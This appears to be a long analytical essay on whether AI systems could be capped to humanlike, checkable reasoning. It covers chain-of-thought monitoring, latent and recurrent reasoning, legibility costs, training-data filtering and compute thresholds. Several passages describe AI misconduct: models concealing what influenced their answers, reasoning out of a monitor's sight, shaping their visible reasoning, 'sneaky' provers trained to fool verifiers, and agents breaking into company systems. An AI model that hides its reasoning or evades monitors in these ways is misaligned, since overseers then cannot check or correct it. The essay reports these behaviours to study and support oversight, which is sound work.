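Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out something that mattered by adding a misleading hint to the prompt. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with the hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Korbak and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete.

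*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports an experiment in which 12 reasoning models that anyone can download were given hints. These models write a thinking text, which users often don't see, before they answer. In 10,506 cases, a hint influenced the model.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | about 32% |
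| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone reading the thinking text would have learned about the hint in roughly 88% of cases, compared with roughly 33% for someone reading only the answers. The gap between thinking and answer varied widely by model and type of hint, exceeding 90% for some combinations.

An 88% acknowledgement rate is good for spotting trouble but less good for enforcing an operation cap. In about 1,240 cases, the model gave no sign of what had swayed it, so a reviewer could have approved every line of its reasoning and still missed the reason for its answer. Even when a model mentions a hint, it can misdescribe the part the hint played.

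But taking a hint requires almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without working memory. Korbak and colleagues object that faithfulness tests usually rely on simple questions and don't distinguish what a model needs to write from what it tends to write. The hint experiment is therefore mostly evidence about what models tend to write.

Written reasoning seems to reveal more when the task requires it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that on hard enough tasks the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation, which forces models to reveal their reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI varied how much effort its models put into reasoning and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. It tested this with a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's reasoning and flags misbehaviour.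 *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitorability by multiplying the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% and wrongly flags 20% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can also be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

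A monitor can catch misbehavior from a small part of a model's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models often write things like "Let's hack", and one such phrase is enough to raise an alarm. An inspector checking an operation cap needs to see every step that mattered, so a model that is easy to monitor can still fail the inspection if its written reasoning leaves some of those steps out.

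Sometimes the error is visible in the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines solutions in which models took a clearly illogical step and carried on as if it were sound. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended thinking turned off, judged its own solutions in a separate conversation, it flagged all 13 in which people had confirmed such a step. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. However, Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so it may just have been too quick to flag them. For a cap on followable steps, a visible illogical step is more manageable than a hint the model uses but never mentions, because a careful reviewer can find the step in the text and reject it.

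Training can make written reasoning better or worse evidence of the steps a model takes. When developers reward only correct final answers, the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look respectable, which Korbak and colleagues see as a reason to trust it somewhat. But the model isn't rewarded for staying readable either, and earlier research suggests that models trained this way can drift away from legible English. Process supervision, which rewards the reasoning steps themselves, could keep them readable. But it rewards only what graders see, so a developer who enforces the cap by grading the chain of thought may make it worse evidence of compliance. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether process supervision would still be worthwhile, since it might also lead models to reason more safely.

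### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning happens without written text. Normally, the last layer of a transformer produces a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model uses this vector to score every token it knows, picks one, and feeds that token back into the first layer. The next step doesn't receive any information in the vector that the chosen token didn't express, except for what the model can retrieve from its layers when processing later tokens.

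In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built a system called Coconut. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight back in as the next input. It repeats this for several rounds, then returns to ordinary tokens to write its answer.

A vector can hold much more information than a word can. Choosing one of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 64,000 bits, although a model would use only part of that capacity.

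Hao and colleagues found that one vector could represent several possible next steps at once. Suppose a puzzle lists one-way roads between towns and asks whether someone can get from Ashby to Elmton. Three roads leave Ashby, each to a different town. A model that reasons in writing tends to follow one road to a dead end, then start again. Coconut can consider all three towns together, then all the towns reachable from those, until it reaches Elmton. It outperformed written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of search, and offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computation.

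A 2025 successor, CODI, learns from written reasoning instead of simply dropping it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a teacher that writes out its steps and a student that learns to reach the correct answer using vectors. Training also pushes the student's internal numbers to match the teacher's at certain points in the reasoning, so the student inherits some of the teacher's step-by-step structure. The teacher's text might therefore help an inspector interpret the student's numbers at those points, but the student can still do something different between them. The 2026 study tested both methods on small models, the largest with about four billion parameters.

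When a model reasons in vectors instead of text, a reader can't pick out a line and dispute it or ask a colleague to check it. Someone has to translate the vectors first, and the current tools for this are expensive and sometimes add false details. A vector that represents three towns at once may also have no natural translation as a single step in an argument.

Accident investigators would also lose evidence if written reasoning left out the steps that matter. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of OpenAI and other companies, including Hugging Face. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that he and the other investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

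Latent reasoning may still be humanlike. People often think without words, and a system that reasoned in vectors might use the same method as a person. A cap on method, or on the steps a person could perform, could permit such a system in principle, but inspectors couldn't enforce the cap by reading the system's reasoning, because it wouldn't be written down.

### How far leading developers have gone

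Fortune (2026) reported in September, following The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. The model runs its internal vectors through the same layers more than once before writing the next token, which lets it do more reasoning without writing it out. The news alarmed many safety researchers. Greenblatt said it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He worried mainly that developers would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors.

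*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who replied a few hours later that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues, so he knew what was at stake.

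If his figure is right, the argument that hard problems require writing still holds for Astra, but the threshold is higher. A model that runs its 100 layers twice can do 200 dependent operations before it has to write. With the 300 rules, it needs to write down one intermediate result instead of two. A system like Coconut has no such threshold, because it can keep feeding vectors back for as long as its developers allow.

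The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that reusing layers increases the hidden computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, but doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought. A larger model could also need fewer written steps. So a rule that banned only recurrence would miss much of the problem. A limit on the total number of dependent operations between one written token and the next would address more of it.

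OpenAI researchers deny that Astra reasons in vectors instead of text. Tomek Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, said that the day a leading developer trained such a model at full scale would be one of the darkest of the current AI era. The available evidence suggests that at least one leading developer uses a limited amount of extra hidden computation, and that reasoning entirely in vectors remains a research technique. Outsiders cannot check much of this because OpenAI has not published the details of Astra's design.

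### Harder problems with nothing written down

A model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down even if its design stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tracks how much they can do without a chain of thought. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

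凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. The researchers estimated how long a strong competition student would need for each problem. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model they had tested before could solve problems that would take the student more than about 6 minutes.

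There is some reason to doubt the size of the jump. Before Astra's release in September, AISI had made a hurried estimate of about 30 minutes. In a passage of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, AISI warned that this estimate might be inflated because Astra could have seen the problems, or similar ones, during training. If the December test used the same problems, the doubt applies there too. OpenAI also doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning turned off, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

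If the figures are roughly right, the increase from 6 minutes to 40 is almost sevenfold. Pachocki's statement rules out that much growth in the depth of OpenAI's current models, so more dependent operations per token can't be the whole explanation. A student who spends 40 minutes on a problem probably spends most of that time on approaches that fail. A model that recognises the right approach at once may need only a short calculation, and it can do some of the work in parallel. A problem can therefore take a person a long time without requiring so many dependent operations that a transformer has to write out intermediate steps.

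This weakens the hope that models will need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. If a model can do 40 minutes of a student's work between one token and the next, its chain of thought can be a few readable lines with much of the reasoning between them missing. A reviewer might confirm that each line is true without knowing how the model got from one to the next.

In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied what affects how well models do without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* compares the effects of pretraining (the initial training to predict text), model design, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They found that models do better without written reasoning when pretraining has given them a lower perplexity, and that some design changes also help.

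Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Training text often gives a problem and then its answer, with no working in between. To predict that answer well, a model has to do the work inside its layers. This may partly explain why unwritten reasoning increases as prediction improves and perplexity falls.

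If lower perplexity lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, the decline in visible reasoning will be hard to avoid, because developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without writing. A correlation across models doesn't isolate the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be bigger. But a developer who makes a model bigger to improve its predictions loses visible reasoning whether the cause is size or perplexity.

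*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress doesn't account for Astra, because the trend in capabilities would have put it at between 5 and 9 minutes. It concludes that something else must have changed, possibly the recurrent depth or some accidental pressure on the chain of thought in training. OpenAI says that neither played a major part. The essay argues that OpenAI's explanation, general progress, would be worse if true, because a developer can reverse a training mistake more easily than it can stop making models smarter.

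Google DeepMind also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. Models can also influence what their written reasoning shows. OpenAI found this ability to be weak in March 2026, but Wang and colleagues report that some kinds of training can increase it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves.

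Developers might deliberately reverse some of these changes, but nobody has yet established how much performance they would lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for how much information it gives about the model's own output. Suppose that, before reading the reasoning, an observer thinks a model equally likely to give any of four answers. If the reasoning narrows these to two, it supplies one bit of information, and if it leaves only one, it supplies two bits. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to tailor its reasoning to one.

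They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons, and all three became easier to monitor. With ordinary models, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants warning of what a model is about to do. They help less with an operation cap, because text can predict an answer without recording how the model found it. If a model reached an answer through a step it didn't write down and then added a textbook derivation, an observer could still predict the answer from the text, and the derivation would earn the full reward.

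## What the restriction costs in performance

An operation cap may leave a developer with a weaker product, a bigger computing bill or a later launch. Critics argue that if capped systems are worse, most developers will build uncapped ones and most users will choose them. In their view, the danger comes from the most powerful systems in use, whoever built them, so a cap that only cautious developers accept protects no one, not even those developers' own customers. The strength of this competitiveness objection depends on how large these disadvantages are and whether buyers care about anything besides performance.

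When Conjecture published its cognitive emulation plan in February 2023, some readers objected that it would take too long. One would have liked the project much more seven years earlier, but thought it would now take "huge miracles to finish in time". Another endorsed the general approach but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and expected ordinary machine learning to become catastrophically dangerous within about five. That reader thought the plan made sense only if somebody else was working to delay the danger. A third thought a cognitive emulation was harder to build than any other AGI, so some other system would be the first to help with safety research and would probably become dangerous before the emulation caught up.

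One reader responded with the example of the human genome, where a competitor using a different technology started nearly seven years after the first sequencing project and finished at about the same time. But a late starter needs a faster method to catch up, and Conjecture described its own path as slower. In a footnote, it compared the two approaches to the chess programs AlphaZero and Deep Blue. AlphaZero was more powerful and in some sense simpler, while Deep Blue required a lot of specialised human work and was far weaker.

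Conjecture's project ended without a published humanlike component, and in 2026 uncapped models disproved the Jacobian conjecture and settled the invariant subspace problem. Both outcomes fit the critics' forecast. But Conjecture had 20 people and couldn't afford to train a model from scratch, so its project is weak evidence of how long a well-funded effort would take.

### What human games were worth in Go

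The clearest early measurement comes from the board game Go. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the games of human experts. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, the self-taught network also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

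AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the opening sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then shifted toward some that people did not know. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost at once.

Neither network would meet a cap on operations that covered the whole computation, because both players searched through far more positions than a person could. The experiment measured only how much performance is lost by learning solely from human play. That loss is likely to be large in Go, because the rules determine who won, so a computer can generate and score millions of games without help. A computer can't generate and score examples of treating patients or running a school in this way.

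Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from cases like this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building researchers' own understanding of a task into a program helps only for a while. As computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, keep improving until they outperform the programs built on that understanding. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

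If Sutton is right, a capped system falls further behind every year. It depends on human ideas about how to do the task, which improve slowly, while uncapped systems benefit from every new generation of chips. A gap of two or three percentage points today would then be a poor predictor of the gap in five years.

The history is more mixed than Sutton's essay suggests. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search, but its engineers had given it thousands of features for judging a position. Language models are general learners, but they learn mostly from human writing. Sutton's argument is also stronger against some caps than others. He warns against building human ideas into a system, which is what happens when a rule requires a machine to use a person's method. A rule that people must be able to check the steps still lets the system find its own, and a developer can use computing power to make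 those steps easier to check.

### Answers that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much such checking reduces performance on primary-school mathematics. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, began to include several approaches to each problem, and became largely unintelligible late in training. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

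The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on examples that included the sneaky solutions, and repeated the cycle for several rounds.

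By the end of this training, contractors could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as those it had written beforehand, and the model solved many more problems than before. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, 60% compared with 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

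A loss of twenty points is large on problems meant for children, and few businesses would accept it. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the figure is too pessimistic, because the model had to use the same text both to work out its answer and to prove it. They suggest letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the result into something people can check.

Kim and Lee tried this with Llama 2, a small open model. A solver trained only for correctness got 57.0% of the test problems right. A separate translator then rewrote its solutions for a smaller verifier while keeping the solver's answers, and accuracy barely fell, to 56.9%. A model trained to do both jobs at once got 22.3% right, though Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the difference may be because they didn't let it reason before writing its proof. They also ran no tests with people, so the benefit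 to human readers is unproven.

The translator preserves performance because it leaves the solver unrestricted. A reader checks a proof that may have nothing to do with how the solver found the answer. Such a proof would satisfy a cap on finished answers, as the Jacobian counterexample does. But if a developer wants the cap to cover the solver's own steps, this method can't avoid the performance loss.

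The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked with a verifier that had used a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With one that had used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a prover that was both weak and hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the work. If so, making answers checkable will sacrifice more performance as systems become more capable relative to the people checking them.

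### Reasoning that people can follow

The Chinese company DeepSeek has already accepted slightly worse performance because people preferred more readable output. When it trained models by reinforcement learning, their reasoning began to mix languages, so it added a reward for keeping to one language. It tested the effect on a model with seven billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports comparable results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in coding. But keeping to one language is a very mild restriction, since an English speaker may still be unable to follow reasoning written entirely in English.

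In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a more demanding restriction. They cut off a model's reasoning after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length, and had several other models continue from each point. The first model earned a reward whenever another model reached the same answer, whether or not the answer was correct. This encourages reasoning that others can follow, although the others here were models, not people.

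They trained two open models with about 14 billion parameters each. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of reasoning problems.

| What training rewarded | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Followable reasoning only | 48.1% | 49.3% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Followable reasoning, then correct answers | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Rewarding only followable reasoning lowered one model's score by 3.2 points and the other's by 2.2. It also raised the rate of disclosing that a hint had changed the answer by about four points. Combining this reward with one for correct answers worked badly because the two conflicted. Training in two stages, with the second correcting only the final answers, worked better. The models ended up more accurate than before training and kept most of the gain in disclosure.

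Sivakumaran and colleagues say this avoids the trade-off, and it does when compared with the original models. But a competitor would compare it with the same model trained only for correct answers. By that comparison, the two-stage method scores 1.0 points lower for Qwen3 and 1.6 points lower for Phi-4. These losses are small, far below Kirchner's twenty points. The restriction is also weaker, though, because a reader can follow the text without knowing whether the model left something out.

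Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can also take more computing power. OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. But the smaller model used more computing power, and the larger model would have been slightly more capable if it had used the same extra amount to reason for longer. OpenAI calls this difference a monitorability tax and says developers may have to accept it as the stakes rise. OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would spend waiting.

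Readability and ability don't seem to trade off at a fixed rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared the two in small models during reinforcement learning and found a weak and inconsistent relationship. In one model, the more capable versions were easier to monitor in mathematics but often harder to monitor elsewhere. In another, the more capable versions were harder to monitor in mathematics. Training one very small model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. A developer therefore can't infer the performance loss from somebody else's experiment, and may find that it is close to zero in one product and too large to accept in another.

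### The price of writing everything down

AI companies face commercial pressure to move away from written reasoning because of speed and cost as well as accuracy. Fortune reports that recurrent depth, the technique that caused alarm over OpenAI's Astra, reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, and that many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. A competitor that ruled out the technique would have to charge more or earn less.

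*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) shows how a model might save time by not writing out its reasoning. Its system, LOTUS, places a block of blank positions between the question and the answer and runs the whole block through the network several times. LOTUS works on all the positions at once, whereas a model that writes its reasoning has to produce one token after another. In training, each position has to predict the matching token of a written solution, but in use LOTUS writes only the answer.

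On primary-school mathematics, a LOTUS model with three billion parameters came within one point of the accuracy of reasoning written as compact equations, and finished the thinking stage 2.5 times as fast. Compared with reasoning written in ordinary sentences, it was about equally accurate and 6.9 times as fast. At that ratio, a cap that required full sentences would turn ten seconds of thinking into more than a minute, with no noticeable gain in accuracy. A delay that long could decide which product a company buys for its customer service line.

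The same experiments complicate Sutton's argument. Earlier systems that reasoned in vectors, with less guidance from written solutions, performed worse than written reasoning once models passed one billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. Fan and colleagues found that closing the gap required training each position on written steps. They could also recover most of those steps by passing the finished vectors through the model's output layer. At this scale, steps that people can read also helped the model's performance. Larger models may depend on them less, and a recovered step doesn't show everything the network did during its loops.

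A developer may be able to combine hidden and written reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes a coding model that runs its vectors through the same layers twice. Combining this loop with a written chain of thought improved performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. Further loops did not help enough to justify the extra computation. For this model, a rule that allowed one extra pass and required written reasoning would have sacrificed very little performance, while a ban on looping would have lost the combined benefit.

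Other faster designs may have little effect on how easily a model can be monitored. Google's DiffusionGemma composes a whole block of text at once instead of one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, possibly because it still reasons through the blocks in order. The researchers still suspect that some of its reasoning isn't visible.

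### A theorem about systems that are never wrong

These experiments don't show whether better engineering could eliminate the performance loss. A mathematical result in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), presented in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing, appears to rule that out. The paper proves that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in its reasoning at the same time, but what this implies for the performance loss depends on how it defines those three properties.

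A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it answers "don't know". A group of people trust it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses the task of deciding whether a computer program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes another program P and a transcript T. G checks whether T is a genuine record of the AI system, A, examining P and concluding that P stops on every input. If T is not such a record, G stops immediately. Otherwise, G runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's output.

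If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. But A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, G could be given a copy of itself and the transcript, and it would then run itself on that same input and return something different from its own result, which is impossible. So A has to answer "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can still use the first sentence of this paragraph to prove that G always stops, which solves a problem that A can't.

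A could follow the same argument, but the argument assumes that A is accurate. People who trust A accept this assumption. If A also accepted it and announced the conclusion, that would create the contradiction. Training a new system to recognise G helps only temporarily, because a different program causes the same problem for the new system.

Under these very strict definitions, one wrong answer in a billion makes a system inaccurate, and failing on one contrived program makes it less than human. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result is worst-case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they also prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities within 25 percentage points of the truth.

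The theorem matters less for operation caps than its title suggests. It applies to any computer program, whatever kind of steps it takes. An uncapped competitor that was accurate and trusted would fail in the same way, so the result doesn't put capped systems at a disadvantage. It does rule out promising that a system is both infallible and equal to people on every problem they can solve, but supporters of the cap don't need to promise that. They want machines that make familiar mistakes, and a machine that makes mistakes isn't accurate under the theorem's definition. Leahy did promise building blocks with "perfect accuracy", but he expected each to do a narrow job.

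The theorem also covers checking whether a program ever does something on a list of harmful actions. If a developer used an accurate and trusted AI system to review an agent's library of skills, the system would have to answer "don't know" for some conceivable skills even though a person could prove the answer. Those cases would go to human reviewers. The proof doesn't show how often they would arise in practice, and only a skill that refers to its own reviewer can cause this particular problem.

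### Why buyers might accept a weaker system

Buyers in regulated work may prefer a system they can audit to the most capable one, contrary to the assumption behind the competitiveness objection. Sivakumaran and colleagues mention medicine, law and scientific research as fields where people need a faithful explanation as well as an answer. Kirchner and colleagues point to courts, which have to publish written opinions to justify their decisions.

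A capped system can be less accurate than an uncapped one and still let fewer errors through if people can check its work. For example, an insurer with 10,000 claims to settle might have an uncapped system that gets 97% right, but nobody can follow its reasoning, so 300 errors go through. A capped system might get only 94% right, but if a clerk can check each decision in a minute and catches four out of five errors, only 120 go through. The checking would take about 167 hours. If errors lead to lawsuits, the insurer would be better off with the capped system.

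An insurer needs a justification it can check, and a translator like Kim and Lee's might provide one for an uncapped system. If regulators accept any sound justification, the insurer will probably buy the stronger solver and have a translator rewrite its answers. The cap would have commercial value if regulators insisted on knowing how the system actually reached its decision.

Another reply is that the cap may be needed only for a while. Conjecture hoped to use capped systems to speed up research on aligning stronger ones, after which developers could relax the limit. A temporary cap gives Sutton's gap less time to grow. A company nine months ahead of its rivals could also accept a three-month delay and still be first. A company in second place has no lead to give up, and the leader will be less willing to accept a delay as the others catch up. The reader who wanted someone to delay the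 danger raised a reasonable point, since an international agreement could in principle give everyone that time.

Supporters can also point out that a system needn't be superhuman to be very valuable. People of ordinary ability do most paid work today, and a firm would gain from getting the same work for a tenth of the price, even from a system with no original ideas. But as with any limit on total work, it is hard to decide how many copies to allow. Profit grows with the number of copies, so a developer under competitive pressure will want the loosest limit it can get.

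These replies are most convincing for routine and regulated work, where buyers already know what a good result looks like. They are weaker for a drug company that wants a molecule no chemist has thought of, or a government that wants to break a rival's codes. Such buyers will pay for the most capable system they can get, and their uses are also those where an uncapped system could do the most harm. The drug company might still accept a cap that allowed any step people could follow, if its chemists could check the proposed molecule, but it would go to a competitor if the cap allowed only steps a chemist could have taken unaided.

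## Whether a ceiling could be enforced

Enforcing a limit requires a developer to keep its own model within it, an outsider to be able to confirm this, and somebody to hold every other developer to the same rule. Almost all experience so far is with capability ceilings, because what a system achieves is easier to measure than how it reasons.

### Leaving material out of training

One way to limit what a model can do is to leave relevant material out of its training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released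 version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from better general programming skill. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and Mateusz acknowledged that such skill overlaps with hacking. The removal also did little to keep hacking skills from the public, since by Moonshot's count a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

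Filtering worked much better for biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on dangerous biology. The strictest filter used a list of keywords such as "pathogen" and removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the collection. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore some of them. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered model on questions about subjects such as risky virus research, and no better than chance on one form of the test. Outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

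O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but it did not undo the filtering. It is harder to give a model an ability it never acquired than to restore one it has but doesn't use. Maia-2 already had the means to find expert moves, and retraining its last layer brought those moves back.

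O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. But if a model can piece together a hacking skill from ordinary programming, removing every text that mentions the skill won't stop the model from learning it.

The biology result gives some support to Conjecture's hope of building models without unwanted facts, although leaving out one subject is much easier than leaving out all of them. The result comes from multiple-choice tests of small models that were weaker than others of their size. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was trained on, much as the models in Abreu and colleagues' experiments combined facts that no single expert knew.

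Filtering training data also doesn't change how a model reasons. A model that has never read about viruses may still add numbers by rotating points on a helix, so a developer can't enforce a cap on operations by removing data.

### What users can add after the test

A test measures a model with the tools and time that the tester allowed. Users can change both, and sometimes the model too.

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the filtered models then did well. This suggests that a search engine could supply much of what the filter had removed. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

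The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good material to be harder, because the set of documents and test questions they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter an amateur working alone but is unlikely to deter a government.

More computing time can also raise a model's success rate without changing the model. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt records a 5% success rate. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, and can see whether any of them worked, succeeds with probability

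1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Letting a model think for longer on a single attempt has a similar effect, as OpenAI's comparison of smaller and larger models showed.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, the 2023 survey that measured the gain from checking solutions step by step, tried to express such improvements in terms of training compute (the total number of operations used in training). It estimated how much extra compute would have raised a model's score by the same amount. For most of the techniques it reviewed, the equivalent was more than a fivefold increase, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Those that required fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The techniques are now old, but developers have since come to rely much more on tools and long reasoning.

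A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, limit its tools and running time, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Moonshot gave up those controls when it published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. A ceiling on an open-weight model has to hold against anything users ever do to it, but a tester can try only a few of those things.

### What an inspector can count

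A developer that kept to an operation cap would have trouble proving it, because no accepted test shows that a system uses only human operations. Different methods can give the same answers, so outputs alone do not reveal which operations produced them, and current tools explain only part of what happens inside a model. The claim also covers every input the system might receive. A single step that no person could follow would disprove it, and even a thousand clean inspections would not rule out such a step on the next input.

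A capability ceiling is a little easier to check, because a model that solves a forbidden task has exceeded it. But a model that fails may still be able to solve the task with a better prompt or more time. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

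Regulators therefore count things that are easier to measure. The usual choice is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes how the European Commission uses such operation counts as a proxy for a model's generality and capability.

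The European Union's AI Act and the Commission's guidelines use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes using it to forbid some systems. The European figures below come from CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

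| Compute | Source of the limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations in training | EU guidelines | A model that generates text, sound, images or video generally counts as general-purpose, and its developer must document it |
| 10²⁵ operations in training | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, though the developer may contest this |
| 10²⁷ operations in training | Aguirre | Ban |
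| 10²⁰ operations a second in use | Aguirre | Ban |

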